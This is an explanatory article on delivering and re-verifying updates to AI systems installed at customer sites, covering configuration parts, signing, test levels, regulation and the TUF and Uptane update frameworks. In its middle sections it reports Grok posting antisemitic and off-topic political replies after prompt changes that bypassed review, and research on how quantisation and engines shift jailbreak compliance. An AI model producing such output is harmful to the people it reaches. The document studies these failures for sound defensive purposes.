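# Updating AI systems installed on customer premises and re-verifying their behaviour

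## What is installed at the customer's site and who can change it

An on-premises AI system runs on hardware in the customer's building or private network instead of in its developer's data centre. Hospitals, factories, banks and government departments run AI this way, often because laws or contracts limit where their data may go. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that the Turkish bank Akbank must keep its systems and data inside Turkey, and that many Brazilian law firms need to keep client files in their own data centres.

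A company that hosts its own model changes it in one place, and every customer has the new version the same day. An update to an on-premises system has to be delivered to each site (the customer's premises and the hardware there that runs the AI system), and someone has to install it. Some customers install updates at once and others wait a year, so sites end up running different versions. The vendor may be unable to tell whether an update worked.

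### The parts of a site configuration

The model is only one of the parts that determine what a user sees. The site configuration is the exact set of parts in use at one site, and changing any of them can alter the system's behaviour.

| Part | What it is | How a change could alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training produced and from which the model computes its output | New weights can change any answer, including answers that nobody meant to affect. |
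| Inference engine | The program that loads the weights and runs the computation | A new version may add numbers in a different order, and a tiny rounding difference can tip the choice of one word and so of every word after it. |
| Drivers | The software between the engine and the AI chips | A new driver may use different arithmetic routines, or crash and stop the machine. |
| Prompts | Standing instructions that accompany every request | One edited sentence can change the tone, format or refusals in all replies. |
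| Filters | Automatic checks on what goes in and what comes out | A stricter threshold blocks legitimate requests, and a looser one lets harmful ones through. |
| Retrieval data | Documents that the system searches before it answers | A revised dosing guide changes the advice while the model stays the same. |
| Tools | Other programs that the model can call, such as a database search | A renamed database field can make a call fail, and a new tool gives the model a way to act that it lacked before. |
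| Settings | Values such as the maximum input length or the randomness in word choice | A lower length limit can cut the end off a long patient record without warning. |

Two sites with identical weights can therefore behave differently. Parts also tend to change together. Many applications reach their models through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models came to Bedrock in July 2026, they ran on what Amazon (2026) called a "next-generation inference engine". A customer who moved to them from an older model may have changed weights and engine at once. If the answers then shifted, an engineer without a record of the weights and engine versions could not tell which change was responsible.

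Who may change each part depends on how the customer obtained the system.

### Open weights run by the customer

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The customer copies the files onto its own machines, picks an inference engine and writes its own prompts. According to TechCrunch, as relayed by Infobae, more and more companies are adopting such models on their own equipment to avoid depending on a private laboratory.

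The customer decides on all eight parts here. The developer has no access to the installed copy and so cannot change or remove it. Cornelißen (2026) treats this as the deciding point in *Claude on-premises*, arguing that an organisation has to consider open models if it needs to keep operating after a vendor refuses to serve it or is no longer allowed to.

A customer with that control also has to manage the updates. The weights come from one organisation, the engine often from a separate software project and the drivers from the chip maker, each on its own schedule. The customer's engineer has to follow security notices from all of them and test a combination that perhaps no other site runs. Third parties also republish popular models in converted form, for instance with the weights rounded to fewer digits to fit on smaller hardware. A converted copy may work well, but it is not the file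 the developer issued, so the developer's test results do not automatically apply to it.

### Vendor-operated equipment: AWS AI Factories

A customer can also house the equipment and leave its operation to the vendor. AWS (2025) launched AI Factories, which work this way, in December 2025. On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that Anthropic's Claude models would run in them. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the chips, networking, storage and software. Inference, the computation that turns a prompt into an answer, takes place on that equipment, inside the customer's security perimeter. AWS offers OpenAI's models on the same terms, though Enter.co's *Claude en centros de datos* notes that their availability depends on geography.

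The offer is new. Amazon says the Brazilian legal-software company Forlex, the oil company Petrobras and Akbank are "looking to" use it, and Petrobras says it is still exploring the idea.

AWS controls most changes. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists lifecycle management, meaning upgrades and replacements over the equipment's life, among AWS's tasks. Enter.co notes that the customer does not download the model, and Cornelißen found no statement from either company that a customer may own the weights or take them elsewhere. New Claude models arrive when they appear in AWS Regions, the clusters of data centres that serve AWS's ordinary cloud customers. AWS and Anthropic decide which models a given country gets.

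The customer keeps control of the prompts its staff write, the documents it supplies and the tools it connects. It also agrees with AWS on the nationality and security clearance that the operating staff must have. An application on Bedrock specifies which model it calls, so it need not switch when a new model arrives. It would have to switch if its current model were withdrawn, and the customer cannot veto a withdrawal.

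Less is public about how updates reach the equipment. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始*, a short Japanese news summary, describes a diagram of the system that Anthropic has released. Inference and automated safety checks run in the customer's data centre, and prompts, answers and retained data stay there. Management and software updates reportedly pass through an AWS Region outside it. AWS's product page confirms that AWS operates the infrastructure and that firmware updates happen while the equipment stays in service, but it does not describe the route that updates take.

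Other evidence is consistent with the reported route but doesn't prove it. Cornelißen, citing Anthropic, writes that an AI Factory, once running, is connected to the AWS services the customer already uses. Cornelißen found no description from either company of fully offline operation. An older AWS product, Dedicated Local Zones, also places equipment at a location the customer chooses, and the customer manages it with AWS tools that run in a "parent" Region. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* calls the two products similar.

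If the report is right, "on premises" means that the customer's prompts stay on site, but new code still comes in from a place the customer does not control. AWS's main security promise, which it calls Zero Operator Access, concerns the data. Its Nitro hardware and firmware are meant to keep everyone, including AWS, from reading the customer's workloads. Cornelißen looked for an independent audit of this and found none. AWS also updates the Nitro firmware, so even if the promise holds in full, the protection is only as good as the channel that delivers the updates. Because the equipment keeps running during such an update, the customer's engineer may see no outage to mark when something changed.

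One update can reach several organisations at once, since the customer may share an AI Factory with a group it trusts, such as the agencies of one government.

In November 2026 Anthropic opened a private beta that lets customers run agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks step by step) in their own cloud or on their own premises (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). Cornelißen describes it as a middle way in which the customer chooses the model. The agent's software and its model can then come from different suppliers, so an auditor has to ask about each separately.

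### A disconnected site: Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Some networks may be air-gapped, meaning they have no link to the outside. A disconnected site has no network link to the vendor, so updates reach it on media carried to the site or through a one-way transfer. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is a version of Google's cloud platform for such sites, and customers can run Gemini models on it.

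Google decides what goes into a release, and the people at the site decide when, or whether, to bring it in. Unlike with connected equipment, Google cannot push an urgent fix or withdraw a model remotely. The dispute over Claude on Pentagon networks, covered in the section on attacks, also concerns how much control a vendor keeps inside a customer's network.

Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.14.12 hotfixes* lists what customers receive in one hotfix, a small release issued between regular ones to make repairs. Part of it adds a billing code that Gemini 2.5 Flash requires and the metering that goes with it. The rest repairs a serious fault. Machines on the platform can keep their operating system on an encrypted section of the disk, which a passphrase unlocks at start-up. The passphrase was lost during an upgrade, so the affected machines could not restart and operators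 had to set them up again by hand.

The upgrade that caused this was Google's own, so checking its origin would not have revealed a problem. The hotfix also combines a billing entry for a Gemini model with a change to disk encryption, and a site cannot install one without the other. A reviewer who read only the billing line would have missed the riskier encryption change. At a disconnected site, nobody from the vendor can log in to help, so recovery depends on the people and spare media already in the building.

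### Hashes, signatures and keys

Every site needs a way to check that an update is genuine, and the same method works whether the file arrives over a network or on a disk.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. It also produces 64 characters for a file of weights hundreds of gigabytes long, and flipping a single bit in that file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the site hashes the file it received and gets the value the vendor published, the file arrived intact.

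A hash check depends on where the published hash comes from, because an attacker who replaces a file on a disk can also replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The vendor creates two linked keys, which are large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign files. It distributes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

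The arithmetic works on a small scale. Suppose the vendor's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 33 and 7, and the hash of the update is 4. (A real hash is far larger.)

- To sign, the vendor raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That remainder is the signature, and it travels with the update.
- To check, the site raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The site has also computed the hash of the file for itself. The two values agree, so the installer proceeds.
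- If someone has altered the file on the way, its hash will be different, say 5. The signature still gives 4, and the installer refuses.

A forger would need a number whose cube leaves the remainder 5 when divided by 33, which can be found by trial and error (it is 14). Real keys of this type, known as RSA keys, usually replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and no known method can then find a forgery in any useful time. Real systems add further safeguards, and many use different mathematics, but they still use a secret key to sign and a public key to check.

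The check needs only the file, the signature and the public key, so it suits a site with no network connection. The site must have received the right public key, and the vendor must have kept control of the private key, because anyone who holds the private key can sign any file.

A customer that downloads open weights can check them itself if the developer publishes a signature. If the developer publishes only a hash on a web page, the check is only as trustworthy as that page. On vendor-operated equipment, the vendor's own systems would normally run the check, and the customer has to ask for evidence that they did.

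### Equipment for ten years, models for months

A hospital that buys a scanner with built-in image analysis, or a manufacturer that buys an automated inspection line, often counts on about ten years of service to justify the price. Installation may involve building work, and staff training and regulatory approvals are specific to the machine.

New models are released much more often than on-site equipment is replaced. Amazon's log of OpenAI models on Bedrock lists GPT-5.5 in June 2026, the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September. Developers compete on what their newest model can do, and they can replace a model on their own servers without visiting a customer's site. A site doesn't need to install every release, but even a cautious one that updates twice a year will go through twenty updates in the life of its equipment.

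A site cannot keep everything as it was on the first day. Researchers find security flaws in engines and drivers, which need repair even if the weights never change. A replacement chip may need a newer driver than the one installed. The documents in the retrieval data go out of date. Vendors also stop maintaining old versions, and their support periods rarely match the life of the machine. Eventually the hardware limits what the site can run, since chips bought in the first year may not have enough memory for a model from the eighth. Delaying updates also makes problems harder to trace, because a site that skips five releases and then installs the sixth takes all the accumulated changes at once.

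So each change, whether a new model or a new billing code, raises the same two questions. The first is whether the file is what the vendor issued. A hash and a signature can settle this, and the answer is the same at every site that receives the file. The second is whether the system still behaves acceptably. This depends on the site's prompts, documents, tools and hardware, so the vendor's own tests cannot fully answer it, and someone has to decide beforehand what "acceptably" means there.

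## Sorting changes by how much re-testing they need

A site that installs twenty updates over the life of its equipment cannot run a complete set of behavioural tests on each one, because the tests can take weeks and occupy the specialists who judge the answers. Many updates don't justify that effort. A new billing code, for example, cannot affect the model's output. But testing only when the weights change would miss faults that start in prompts, engines and the equipment that supplies the data. The engineer therefore needs to sort changes before testing them.

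Three levels of testing cover most cases. A smoke test takes minutes and checks that the machine restarts, the weights load and a few standard requests get sensible answers. A targeted test checks the functions that the changed part can affect, plus a small sample of everything else. If someone has revised the dosing guide, for example, the targeted functions would include answering questions about medicines. A full re-evaluation runs the site's whole frozen test suite (a set of test cases that stays the same from version to version) and compares the results with the behavioural baseline, which is the recorded outputs and scores of the version the site is running now.

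### Comparing the old and new configurations

No regulator prescribes the following procedure, but an engineer can carry it out with ordinary tools.

1. Record the configuration in use, with a version number and hash for every part. Read these from the machine, because release notes are often incomplete.
2. Install the update on a test machine and make the same record there. Check it against the manifest, the signed file in which the vendor lists the update's contents. If something changed that the manifest does not list, ask the vendor before going on.
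3. Compare the two records part by part. For prompts, compare the complete text that reaches the model after the software has assembled it. For settings, include the defaults that nobody at the site chose.
4. Give each difference a level from the table below.
5. Give the whole update the highest level that any of its parts needs. If nobody can explain what a change does, run the full re-evaluation.

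| Changed part | Starting level | What raises or lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full | Nothing lowers it. A compressed copy of the same model counts as new weights. |
| Inference engine or drivers | Full | Identical replies to a few hundred fixed requests lower it to a smoke test. |
| Prompts | Full | An instruction that applies to one task needs only a targeted test of that task. |
| Filters | Targeted | A completely new filter raises it to full. |
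| Retrieval data | Targeted | A new search method, or a new document collection, raises it to full. |
| Tools | Targeted | A tool that lets the model act in a new way, such as placing orders, raises it to full. |
| Settings | Targeted | A setting that affects every reply, such as randomness in word choice, raises it to full. |
| Equipment that supplies the system's data | Targeted, on the site's own data | A clear shift in the system's output raises it to full. |
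| Billing, dashboards, disk encryption | Smoke | A path to the model's input or output raises it. |

Even the lowest level of re-testing has to include a restart, because the lost passphrase in Google's upgrade, described in the previous section, did no visible harm until a machine had to restart.

To check a change of engine or driver, the engineer turns off randomness in word choice, sends the same requests one at a time to the old and new configurations, and compares the replies word for word. If all of them match, the arithmetic has probably stayed the same. Some engines vary from run to run, so it is worth running the old configuration twice first. *Vosti* (2026) traces part of this variation in the engines vLLM and SGLang to which requests the engine happens to process together. A mismatch doesn't show whether the system has become worse, so the engineer has to go up a level of re-testing.

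### Prompt and code changes: Grok in 2025

Prompts start at the highest level in the table, even though they may be only a few lines of text. Two incidents with Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, show why. xAI hosts Grok itself, but an on-premises system has the same parts.

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, people had asked about the changing name of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. CNBC reproduced the behaviour. xAI said someone had changed the reply bot's prompt without permission, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. A targeted test on South African politics would have found the new response but missed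 that it also appeared in answers about baseball.

xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. In a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, the company said that the change had circumvented it. A similar thing had happened in February, when, by the account of xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee pushed through an unapproved prompt change and Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. After the May incident xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its checks and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

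Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of the July incident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of Grok, which unexpectedly brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

xAI then ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. It named three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's account, the instruction about tone led Grok to follow hateful posts earlier in a thread when it should have refused to respond. A reviewer might well have approved that line, which would suit many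 customer-service bots. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their prompts and are still predicting the next word. If he is right, reading a prompt can't replace testing it.

A release note could have accurately described the July update as a code change, and an engineer relying on it might have run only a smoke test. The third step of the procedure guards against this by comparing the old and new assembled prompts side by side, which would have made the returning instructions obvious.

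Both explanations come from xAI. Outsiders could see Grok's replies but not the systems that produced them, so they can't confirm the exact causes. The general point doesn't depend on these explanations, since xAI also fixed later problems by changing prompts.

One of those problems arose without an update. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's report that Grok 4, when asked its surname, searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about its own earlier behaviour. xAI responded by adjusting the prompt. A site can have the same problem if its retrieval data or search tool draws on documents that other people edit, so the engineer should also log large revisions of those documents as changes.

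### Engines and lower-precision weights

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured how much the choice of engine matters by running five open-weight models on five engines and on Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. The tests kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, always took the most probable next word, and processed one request at a time. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 78.5% on the reference library and 61.9% on the engine Ollama, and its answers differed on more than 360 of the 1,319 problems. The success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines for the same model. Other models' results hardly changed. Qwen3 4B's GSM8K scores, for example, stayed within 0.4 points of each other.

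Much of the largest gap came from two Ollama defaults that an engineer would have missed by comparing only the settings files. Ollama reduced the probability of words that had already appeared, which harms step-by-step reasoning because that reasoning has to repeat words. Turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. Ollama also inserted an extra start-of-text marker even when the experimenters had told it to leave the prompt alone, and removing the marker gained 7.4 points.

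Smaller differences remained once the defaults matched. To save time, many engines reuse earlier computation when prompts begin with the same text, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Switching this feature off in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, by seven questions, or 3.5 percentage points. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that reliably raised or lowered accuracy across settings.

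These experiments compare different engines, but a site usually moves from one version of an engine to the next. A version update may change very little, or it may change a default, in which case the effect could be as large as the differences between engines. The results are a reason to check each version, but they don't show how often an update will matter.

A result from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three models of about a billion parameters with randomness turned off. Moving from the reference software to vLLM left the Llama and Gemma models almost unchanged, but it shifted the Qwen model's scores by an average of 2.5 points and produced significant differences on 10 of 11 measures. LangChain, a software layer that assembles prompts, moved Llama's scores by about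 five points on average, although the engine and weights were the same. The comparison should therefore also cover updates to the layer around the engine.

Compression is easier to overlook, because a compressed model usually keeps its name. Engineers call the rounding of weights to fewer digits quantisation. In a 4-bit copy each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies and got a different result for each:

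- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in its original form and with 34.8% as a 4-bit copy. The copy also refused more harmless requests that merely looked like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious without becoming better at telling the two apart.
- Qwen2.5-3B changed in the harmful direction when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. An automated judge found that the share of replies that went on to harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya's own labels gave a larger rise with a wide margin of error.
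- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

The number of bits did not predict the outcome, since a different 4-bit format, made with the engine llama.cpp, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. A standard measure of lost capability didn't predict it either, and Kaya concludes that each compressed build has to be compared with its original. The three models are far smaller than those hospitals or banks would normally use for demanding work, so the shifts may differ in size in larger models. Since there is no known shortcut for predicting the direction of a shift, the table lists every compressed copy as new weights.

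In the same experiment, at most 35% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the original's exactly, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The overall rate of harmful replies did not shift measurably, because verdict changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. Many altered replies therefore mean that the system has failed the word-for-word comparison, but an engineer needs the larger test to find out whether it is worse.

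### New versions and new equipment in breast screening

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI that scores mammograms for cancer risk, on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The newer version was better overall, giving the top risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, compared with 642 for the older one. But it gave a lower score to 11 cancers that the older version had given the top score. It also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy, up from 25.2%. A vendor could honestly call this update an improvement, but a clinic would still need to know about the 11 cancers and the extra false alarms before deciding how to use the scores.

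In north-east Scotland, the X-ray equipment changed while the AI stayed the same. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI reader, on 55,916 past breast screens from NHS Grampian. Mia scores each screen from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further checks if the score is above a set threshold. At the maker's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the screens, compared with the 5.0% that the service had recalled.

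The maker then calculated a threshold for the site, and the researchers saw that Mia's recall rate had jumped partway through the period. The jumps came on different dates on four machines, each coinciding with that machine's software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Monthly recall rate | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, with one threshold for the site | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
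| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The staggered dates make the upgrade a convincing cause, because a change in the women attending is unlikely to have followed each machine's maintenance schedule. Radiologists reading the same images were largely unaffected. If the service had been relying on Mia, it might not have noticed the problem until its recall clinic became crowded.

Using separate thresholds for the two software versions (0.2712 and 0.4319) lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but Mia also caught fewer cancers. It flagged 277 of the 303 cancers in the held-out test screens, compared with 298 at the preset threshold. The first human reader had found 261.

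The Scottish evaluation covers one product at one service, but other work is consistent with its findings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system also needed its threshold recalibrated when the team tried it at 12 NHS sites, because the images differed from earlier ones. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* reports many software versions in a single collection of mammograms and warns that differences in image processing may affect AI tools.

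Another department is often responsible for the equipment that feeds an AI system, and that department's engineers may not know the AI exists. The person who keeps the configuration record should therefore list every upstream device and arrange to hear about upgrades before they happen.

### A driver patch bundled with new weights

Suppose a hospital runs a model on a disconnected site to summarise discharge letters. The vendor sends release 8 on a disk and describes it in the accompanying note as "security and quality improvements". An engineer installs it on a test machine and compares the records.

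| Part | In use | Release 8 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 3 | Version 4 | Full |
| Drivers | 5.1 | 5.2, which closes a flaw that lets one program read another's memory | Smoke, if replies match |
| Everything else | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |

Under the fifth step of the procedure, the whole release needs a full re-evaluation. If this takes three weeks because clinicians have to read several hundred summaries, the flaw stays open during that time, and another program on the machine could read patients' letters. The hospital could close the flaw by installing the release at once, but then it would be using summaries that nobody had checked.

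It shouldn't have to choose. If the vendor supplies the two parts separately, the work goes like this:

1. The engineer installs driver 5.2 on the test machine and keeps version 3 of the weights.
2. The engineer restarts the machine and sends it 300 fixed letters, one at a time. All 300 summaries match those from the old driver word for word.
3. The hospital installs the driver the next day, and the flaw is closed.
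4. The clinicians evaluate version 4 of the weights over the following three weeks, on a machine that already has the new driver.

If summaries begin to omit allergies after step 4, the driver is an unlikely cause. If version 4 fails its evaluation, the hospital keeps version 3 with the patch. If the patch and version 4 had been bundled in one release, removing that release would bring back the flaw that the patch fixed.

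This requires extra testing, because the vendor must check that driver 5.2 works with both versions of the weights. Each update that customers can install or skip independently doubles the number of possible configurations, so three updates produce eight. If the vendor requires customers to install them in a fixed order, there are only four, which is a reasonable compromise as long as security fixes come first.

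If step 2 reveals differences, the hospital has to weigh a known flaw against an unknown change in behaviour. For a summarising tool whose output a doctor checks, the hospital could run a targeted test for the most dangerous kinds of error, install the patch and complete the full re-evaluation afterwards. If a system adjusts a machine without human review, it may be safer to disconnect the system until the tests are done.

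Some security fixes work by changing the model's behaviour, such as retraining it to resist a new jailbreak. A stricter filter can serve as a stopgap, since it usually needs only a targeted test.

When negotiating the contract, customers of vendor-operated equipment can ask for notice of each change and for security updates to be delivered separately from new functions. Customers in Europe will have some support from the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of digital products to separate the two where technically feasible.

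### What official texts require

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by the US National Security Agency with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is the guidance closest to an on-premises customer's situation. It addresses organisations that run AI systems from outside developers on their own premises or in private clouds. It recommends a full evaluation before redeploying a new or different version of a model, to confirm that accuracy, performance and security are within acceptable limits. It also recommends applying patches from hardware vendors. If both arrive in one package, an organisation following this advice has to delay the patches until it has evaluated the model, which is another argument for delivering them separately.

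NSA does not define what counts as a different version. A new generation of weights clearly does, but it is unclear whether a 4-bit copy or the same weights on a new engine would. Elsewhere in the document, NSA asks for thorough testing "after modification" without setting a minimum size for the modification.

Under the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) and ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that grew out of it, developers are to treat a major update to an AI system as a new model version and repeat security testing and evaluation. The provision doesn't define "major". Judged by the amount of text involved, the instructions that returned to Grok's prompt in July 2025 would count as a minor update, even though they changed its behaviour.

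The EU AI Act has the most elaborate definition, and it is legally binding. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices and in decisions about jobs or credit. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its beginning, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, so the definition can cover changes that leave the model's weights untouched.

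The definition is partly circular in practice. Accuracy and robustness are among the Act's requirements, so a provider often has to test a changed system to learn whether the change affects compliance and is therefore substantial. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. Customers can also take on the provider's legal duties without intending to, because those duties pass to an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system. A bank could do this by compressing a credit-scoring model to fit its own hardware.

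Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. For systems already on the market by then, the duties generally begin only when their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have their own deadline. An update in 2029 could therefore bring an older system under the Act for the first time.

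In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to get some future changes authorised in advance. Normally a maker has to apply again when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan sets out specific future changes, the tests each must pass and an assessment of the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Under the agency's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change that strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device also needs no new application. A vendor can use that exemption for a security patch released on its own, but not for one bundled with new weights.

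ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2025, has such a plan. The software analyses digital images of biopsy samples to estimate how a patient's prostate cancer will develop. Its maker, Artera, says the plan lets it add support for more slide scanners after validating them itself. This kind of equipment change upset Mia's threshold in Scotland, but here the tests are agreed beforehand. A plan covers only the changes it lists, so the maker still has to judge whether any other change is significant.

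A rule triggered by changes to the AI system might not have covered the Scottish case, where the X-ray software moved to version 1.8 but nobody changed Mia. *Statement 23* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI says agencies should consider changes in a system's context or operational setting when they evaluate a model, but it gives no figure for how large a change must be. A screening service can set that figure from its own records. Mia's monthly recall rate was at most 13.2% with the old X-ray software and at least 23.8% with the new, so a rule to re-test whenever the rate passed 15% would have caught the upgrade on every machine within about a month.

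## Building an authenticated update channel

Before a site tests an update, it has to establish that the files came from the vendor. The update channel is the path those files take through the vendor's build system, a signing key, a server or disk, and an installer. Someone who controls this channel can change anything on the machine. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored the severity of eleven kinds of attack on very small machine-learning devices. Attacks on model updates scored 7.5 out of 10, level with intercepting network traffic and above the other nine. A single bad update can expose a device's data, corrupt its output and stop it working.

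### What a single signature leaves open

Take the hospital whose driver 5.2 closes a flaw in driver 5.1. Suppose the vendor signs every file with one key, and an attacker has taken over the server from which hospitals download them. The attacker doesn't have the key and so can't forge a file, but can still do harm with files that the vendor really did sign:

- The attacker can offer driver 5.1 as if it were new. Its signature is still good, so the installer accepts it and the flaw returns. This is a rollback attack, which means tricking a site into installing an older, genuinely signed version with known flaws.
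- The attacker can keep showing the list of files from before driver 5.2 came out. The hospital sees no update and has no reason to suspect one. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack.
- The attacker can pair new weights with an old inference engine, although the vendor only ever tested them with the new one. This is a mix-and-match attack.

A valid signature doesn't show whether the vendor has since replaced the file or which other files belong with it. Signing everything with one key also makes theft of that key far more damaging, which the next section discusses.

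### The four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification that closes these gaps. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install software on Linux.

TUF adds four small signed files to the files a site installs. A different role signs each one, and a role can be a person, a team or an automated process with its own keys.

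| Role | What it signs | Attack this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Taking over the channel with one stolen key, if the vendor requires several signatures |
| Targets | The length and hash of every file that a site may install | Substituting an altered or unrelated file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Mixing parts of different releases |
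| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file, with a short expiry date | Freezing a site on an old version |

All four files carry version numbers. The site stores the numbers it last accepted and refuses anything lower, which stops a rollback attack.

A site trusts the root keys first and uses them to decide which other signing keys are valid. The vendor has to put their public halves on the machine before delivery, because TUF can't secure the first installation. The private halves should stay offline, for example on hardware in a safe. If the root role has five keys and needs three signatures, a thief with two of the keys can't change which keys the site trusts.

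The snapshot role matters when several organisations contribute to one system. The targets role can delegate part of its authority, so that the chip maker signs the drivers and the vendor's model team signs the weights. The delegation can restrict each signer to certain file names, so a driver key can't approve a weights file. But each signer publishes its own list of files on its own schedule, so an attacker could combine version 12 of the model team's list with an outdated version 8 of the chip maker's list, both with valid signatures. The snapshot file gives the current versions as 12 and 9, so the site rejects the chip maker's version 8.

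An automated process signs a new timestamp file at regular intervals, perhaps daily, even if nothing else has changed. If a site can get only an expired file, its engineers know that someone may be withholding updates, though TUF can't force an update through a blocked network.

The timestamp key has to be on a machine that is always online, where it is easier to steal. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as one reason for keeping the timestamp and snapshot files separate, because the more important snapshot key can then stay offline. Someone who stole only the timestamp key could hide new releases for longer but couldn't get a malicious file accepted.

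Stored version numbers also create a risk. An attacker who obtained the right keys could issue a file with a very high version number, and the site would then refuse every genuine update as too old. Under TUF, the site therefore deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever the root role replaces the timestamp key or the snapshot key.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from a project that makes free signing tools, calls the regular timestamps "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of TUF, since they address a fairly narrow threat. They seem worth the trouble for a connected site, because someone who knows of a flaw in driver 5.1 gains a lot from keeping a hospital on that driver.

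Expiry dates achieve much less at a disconnected site. If a disk arrives every three months, a timestamp that lasts one day will have expired before anyone plugs the disk in. If the vendor makes the timestamp last four months instead, someone who intercepts the next disk can keep the site on its old version for up to four months before the timestamp expires and reveals the problem. A monthly phone call to ask the vendor for the current version number would shorten that period at almost no cost.

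### Uptane and SUIT

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two repositories. The image repository holds all the software the manufacturer has approved, signed with offline keys. The director repository gives each car its own list of what to install, and uses online keys because it has to respond to each car's current state. The car's main computer accepts a file only if it appears in both repositories. An intruder in the director repository could therefore assign a car the wrong approved software but couldn't add software of their own.

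A vendor with 200 sites faces a similar problem, since the sites have different chips and have skipped different releases. Uptane's division would suit the vendor, at least for sites that can report their configuration over a network.

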